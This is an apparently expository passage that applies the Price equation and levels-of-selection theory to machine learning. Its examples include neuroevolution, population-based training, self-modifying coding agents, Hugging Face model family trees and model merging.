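θ stands for the parameters, such as a model's weights or a population's average traits. The force f is the slope of performance on the parameters, and M rescales it. The term b covers other systematic changes, and ξ is noise. For a population with a single trait, Mf is βVar(z), the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the trait's variance. Frank derives the formula for a population of alternative parameter sets, then shrinks the differences between them until only one set remains. The slope across the population becomes the gradient at a point, and in ordinary gradient descent a step size that the programmer chooses replaces the variance.

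Processes can therefore share this form and still differ in what reproduces. Frank's population consists of alternative versions of a whole model, and there is no such population when a program trains only one model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likens the training of one model to the development of a single organism. This is a better comparison because an organism can improve without reproducing, as a runner does by training.

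### Neurons that succeed through their networks

Components reproduce in SANE (Symbiotic, Adaptive Neuro-Evolution), a method from the 1990s. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Symbiotic Evolution* (1996), Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved a population of separate neurons instead of complete networks. Their program joins some of the neurons into a network, tests the network on a task and credits the result to the neurons that took part. After many trials, it breeds new neurons from the most successful ones. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *David E. Moriarty*, each neuron has its own connections and its own fitness value, and the program clears the fitness value at the start of every generation.

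SANE copies neurons but scores networks, which fits MLS1. Like Wilson's temporary groups, the networks affect how well their members do and leave no offspring networks. Suppose neuron A is useful and joins three networks that score 7, 8 and 9, while neuron B does nothing and joins networks that score 3, 4 and 8. B gets the 8 because A is in the same network. Averaging each neuron's scores removes much of this luck, giving A a fitness of 8 and B a fitness of 5.

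The scoring also prevents the kind of conflict that arises between altruists and selfish organisms, because every member of a network gets the same credit for a trial. The within-network term of the multilevel Price equation is therefore zero for that trial, and a neuron cannot gain at its companions' expense. Moriarty and Miikkulainen report that the method encourages cooperation and specialisation. In their test of balancing a pole upright, it found effective networks 9 to 16 times faster than the Adaptive Heuristic Critic, an older learning method, and twice as fast as two other methods.

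Sober and Wilson would call this selection of networks, while Boucher would call it selection of neurons. They would agree on every entry in a complete log of the program, so checking the log would not resolve their disagreement.

### Copying whole models

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg et al., 2017) introduced population-based training, in which a program copies models. Several models train side by side by gradient descent. The program scores each model by its average reward on a task or its performance on data held back from training. From time to time, it may replace a weak model's weights and hyperparameters (the settings that control training, such as the step size) with those of a stronger one. It then alters the copied hyperparameters or draws new ones, and training continues.

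The Price equation can separate the effect of copying from the effect of gradient descent. Suppose four models have accuracies of 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent. The program overwrites the worst with a copy of the best, so the four models leave zero, one, one and two successors. The mean accuracy rises from 75 to 82.5 per cent, so the selection term is 7.5 points. If further training then adds two points to every model's accuracy, the transmission term is 2 points and the mean reaches 84.5 per cent.

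Copying a model also copies its weights, so one could describe the same event as the success of the weights. Models in such a population normally have the same design and therefore the same number of weights. This fixes s in N = C × s, so the number of weights always changes in proportion to the number of models. The weights of the 90 per cent model double because the program scored that model highest, just as a zebra's cells multiply because the zebra had more young.

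Frank lists a method of this kind under multilevel selection and treats the training inside each model as the lower level. By Damuth and Heisler's standard, there is only one level of selection here, because the weights inside a model do not reproduce at different rates. Frank's distinction between heritable and nonheritable learning is more useful for working out what the copies inherit. In population-based training, a copy inherits what its parent learned, while other methods discard it. Frank describes a simplified version of a model by Hinton and Nowlan, in which each individual is a string of 20 binary digits and only one string, the target, succeeds. A random string has about one chance in a million of matching it. Each individual tries random changes during its lifetime, but its offspring inherit the original string. Selection still favours strings that start close to the target, because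 they are more likely to reach it by learning.

A program that copies the model with the best test score favours whatever produced that score. Describing the copying as selection of models or of lineages does not show what goals a model has, if any, or what it would do in other circumstances.

### Agents that edit their own code

More recent methods copy agents, which are language models combined with code that lets them use tools and carry out tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine (*Darwin Godel Machine*, 2025) keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, it picks parents from the archive, and each parent produces a new agent by modifying its own code. The system adds some of the new agents to the archive and discards the rest. The agents cannot change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

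In this case, the code around the language model is what varies and reproduces. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a language model that rewrites agents' code in this way is the source of mutations and not the entity that reproduces, like a chemical that causes mutations in bacteria. Hintze also studies language models that are themselves the replicators, and notes that a model that only copies its weight file cannot evolve, because exact copies do not vary. Some copies may still be copied more often than others, but not because of any inherited difference between them.

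The archive is a growing family tree, so it contains lineages as well as agents. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, uses these lineages to guide the search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the system's measure as "clade-level metaproductivity", which scores an agent by how well its descendants perform. Suppose two agents each solve 40 per cent of a set of tasks, but the first agent's descendants average 55 per cent and the second's average 35 per cent. The clade-level measure ranks the first agent higher, while a search based only on the agents' own scores would treat them alike.

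The score belongs to a clade, but this is not MLS2, because the program still copies agents and does not count offspring clades. The measure is closer to Gardner's reproductive value, although it concerns the quality of an agent's descendants rather than their number.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another extension, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for modifying agents can itself be modified. Offspring can then inherit a better way of producing offspring. The *mutS* mutation in the bacterial mats had a similar role. Finding out whether such a change helps an agent or only its descendants would require following the tree for several generations.

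### Family trees on Hugging Face

Outside such programs, developers do the copying. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models for others to use and adapt. Many entries name the model that the developer started from, so the researchers could reconstruct family trees, some nearly 40 generations deep. They measured how similar two models were by comparing the terms in their metadata (such as licence, languages and task) and model cards (documents that describe the models), rather than by comparing their weights. Terms that were common across models counted for less.

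Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more alike than either was to the parent. If changes were random, each child would change in its own way, and siblings would differ more from each other than from their parent. The changes must therefore tend in the same direction, for example when several developers each turn a multilingual model into an English one. In about 15 per cent of 320,065 parent–child pairs, the two models had different licences, and the changes were mostly from restrictive to permissive. Children's model cards were about half as long as their parents'.

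Laufer and colleagues interpret these trends as responses to environmental pressures, such as demand for English products. The pressures may well be real, but comparing children with their parents measures transmission, not selection. Suppose a parent with a restrictive licence has six children, three with permissive licences, and a parent with a permissive licence has two children, both with permissive licences. The share of permissive licences rises from 50 per cent among the parents to 62.5 per cent among the children. In the Price equation, the selection term is −0.25 because the restrictive parent had more children, and the transmission term is +0.375 because developers changed the licence for half of that parent's children. Permissive licences therefore spread even though selection worked against them. Measuring selection on Hugging Face would require comparing the number of children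 across models with different licences.

The records are also limited to the relationships that developers reported. Versions of one model in different sizes often appear as unrelated ancestors, even if the same company built them together. Two models with identical metadata may behave very differently.

### More models or more branches

The ranking of two model lineages can reverse, much as it did for collectives X and Y. In an invented case, lineages P and Q each start from one base model. Developers fine-tune P's base model once and then make seven quantizations of the result (compressed copies that store the weights less precisely). Three teams fine-tune Q's base model separately, and two of them also publish a quantization. If each fine-tune of a base model starts a new branch that includes everything derived from it, P has eight derived models to Q's five, but only one branch to Q's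 three.

| | New models | New branches | Models per new branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage P | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Lineage Q | 5 | 3 | about 1.7 |

P has gained more models and Q more branches. If both base models had a security flaw that all their descendants inherited, someone counting affected models would find more in P, but someone counting the separate lines of development each base model had started would find more in Q.

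The second count, the number of branches a model has founded, depends on what qualifies as a branch. IBM's Granite 3.1, one of the families that Laufer and colleagues describe, has 146 models descended from the base model over several generations. The base model has 18 direct children, of which five are fine-tunes and the rest quantizations. Only two of the fine-tunes have children of their own. The base model has therefore founded 18 branches if every child starts one, five if only fine-tunes do, and two if only fine-tunes with children do. Biologists have a similar difficulty with species, but an ant colony has boundaries that do not depend on who is counting. A branch of a model family seems to lack such boundaries unless its members share something, such as a team that maintains them all.

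Like a clade, a lineage that includes all of a base model's descendants cannot have offspring. To use MLS2, one has to cut the tree at the branching points and treat each branch as a new collective, as palaeontologists do when they count daughter species.

Both approaches apply once a rule is in place. In an MLS1 study, researchers would count models and test whether belonging to a lineage affects how many derivatives a model gets. One of two equally good models might get more derivatives because its lineage has better software tools. In an MLS2 study, researchers would count branches and compare how many each kind of lineage starts.

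The two counts could disagree for a long time, because branches of model families come close to meeting Bourrat's two conditions for an exception. Copies cost little to store, and a single model is enough to start a branch. But comparing families while they are young may still be misleading. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again, so P may have nearly stopped growing while Q is only beginning. Fine-tunes also have offspring much more often than quantizations do, so Q has better prospects than its five models suggest.

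### What caused the copying

Logs can show what a developer or program copied. Comparing parent and child can show what the child inherited, although for behaviour this requires testing the models, not just reading their metadata. Neither shows why the copying happened. Q may have three branches because its models are good, because its licence allows commercial use, or because its maker is famous. Under Boucher's causal condition, this would count as selection among lineages only if a character of the lineage itself caused the branching.

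A company could test the effect of a licence by releasing the same weights under two licences and counting the derivatives of each. To test the lineage's effect, researchers would have to keep a model the same and change its relatives. They could, for example, compare how often developers build on a model before and after its maker adds other sizes to the family. If the model itself attracts more derivatives afterwards, belonging to a varied lineage has helped it.

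A family tree alone provides weaker evidence. In *Extending a Phylogeny-based Method for Detecting Signatures of Multi-level Selection*, Moreno, Hasanzadeh Fard and colleagues (2025) tested a method for finding conflicts between levels of selection in records of ancestry. It looks for mutations that appear more often than chance would predict but have small or short-lived groups of descendants. This pattern suggests that a mutation helps its bearers at first but harms the lineage later. In simulated epidemics, where faster growth inside a patient could reduce spread to others, the method detected mutations that changed fitness by 30 per cent but not those that changed it by 10 per cent.

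Applied to model families, the same method could easily indicate a conflict between levels where none exists. Quantizations fit the pattern because they appear often and have few descendants. But people make them to run a model on cheaper hardware, and a developer who wants to train the model further usually starts from the uncompressed version. The method also compares each mutation with what chance would produce, and the changes that Laufer and colleagues found were far from random.

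Selection can still occur when developers choose what to copy, as it did when Wade made the choices in the beetle experiment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that consumers and regulators also influence which models people use, ban or copy. Unlike a beetle breeder, however, developers can move an idea between lineages without copying a model. If a team working on P reads about a training technique from Q and adopts it, P's next model acquires a character that it did not inherit from its parent, and the family tree will not show where that character came from.

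### Several parents, or none

Merging creates a more basic problem. Developers can combine the weights of two or more models into one, and evolutionary model merging automates the search for a good combination. A program tries many recipes, such as 70 per cent of one model and 30 per cent of another, scores the merged models and derives new recipes from those that produced the best scores. The program scores models, but it copies and varies the recipes, and the original models need not multiply at all during the search.

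If a developer merges a model from lineage P with one from lineage Q and publishes the result, it is unclear which lineage has gained a model. One could credit each with half, as geneticists do with a child's two parents, or divide the credit by the proportions in the merge recipe. But a model that gets 30 per cent of its weights from P may not get 30 per cent of its behaviour from P. Counting branches is even harder, because the new branch has a parent in each lineage, like a group founded by migrants from several others.

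Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their analysis of inheritance so that every model would have at most one parent. Merges were much rarer than other kinds of derivative. If merges become common, the researchers expect that nearly all the models on the platform could form a single connected family. That would leave no separate lineages to compare, though researchers could still track the models or their individual traits.

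A model can also inherit traits from other models by training on text they generated. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) treats models that learn this way as a population whose members inherit from one another, often from several parents at once. It reports that in documented cases over 98 per cent of the data used to align leading models (train them to behave as intended) was synthetic. Much of a model's behaviour may therefore come from models that its developer did not list as ancestors.

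At the other extreme, a model may change for years without having any offspring. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, argues that today's large language models mostly persist through retraining and updating, and do not reproduce independently. Rainey, one of the biologists behind the bacterial mat experiments, compares this to the inheritance of acquired characters. A retrained version that replaces an older one could be counted as its offspring. But if every company replaced its model this way, every model would have exactly one successor, and the selection term would be zero, as it is for the weights under gradient descent. Selection among such models would begin only when some companies withdrew a model without replacing it, or when one model became the starting point for several others.
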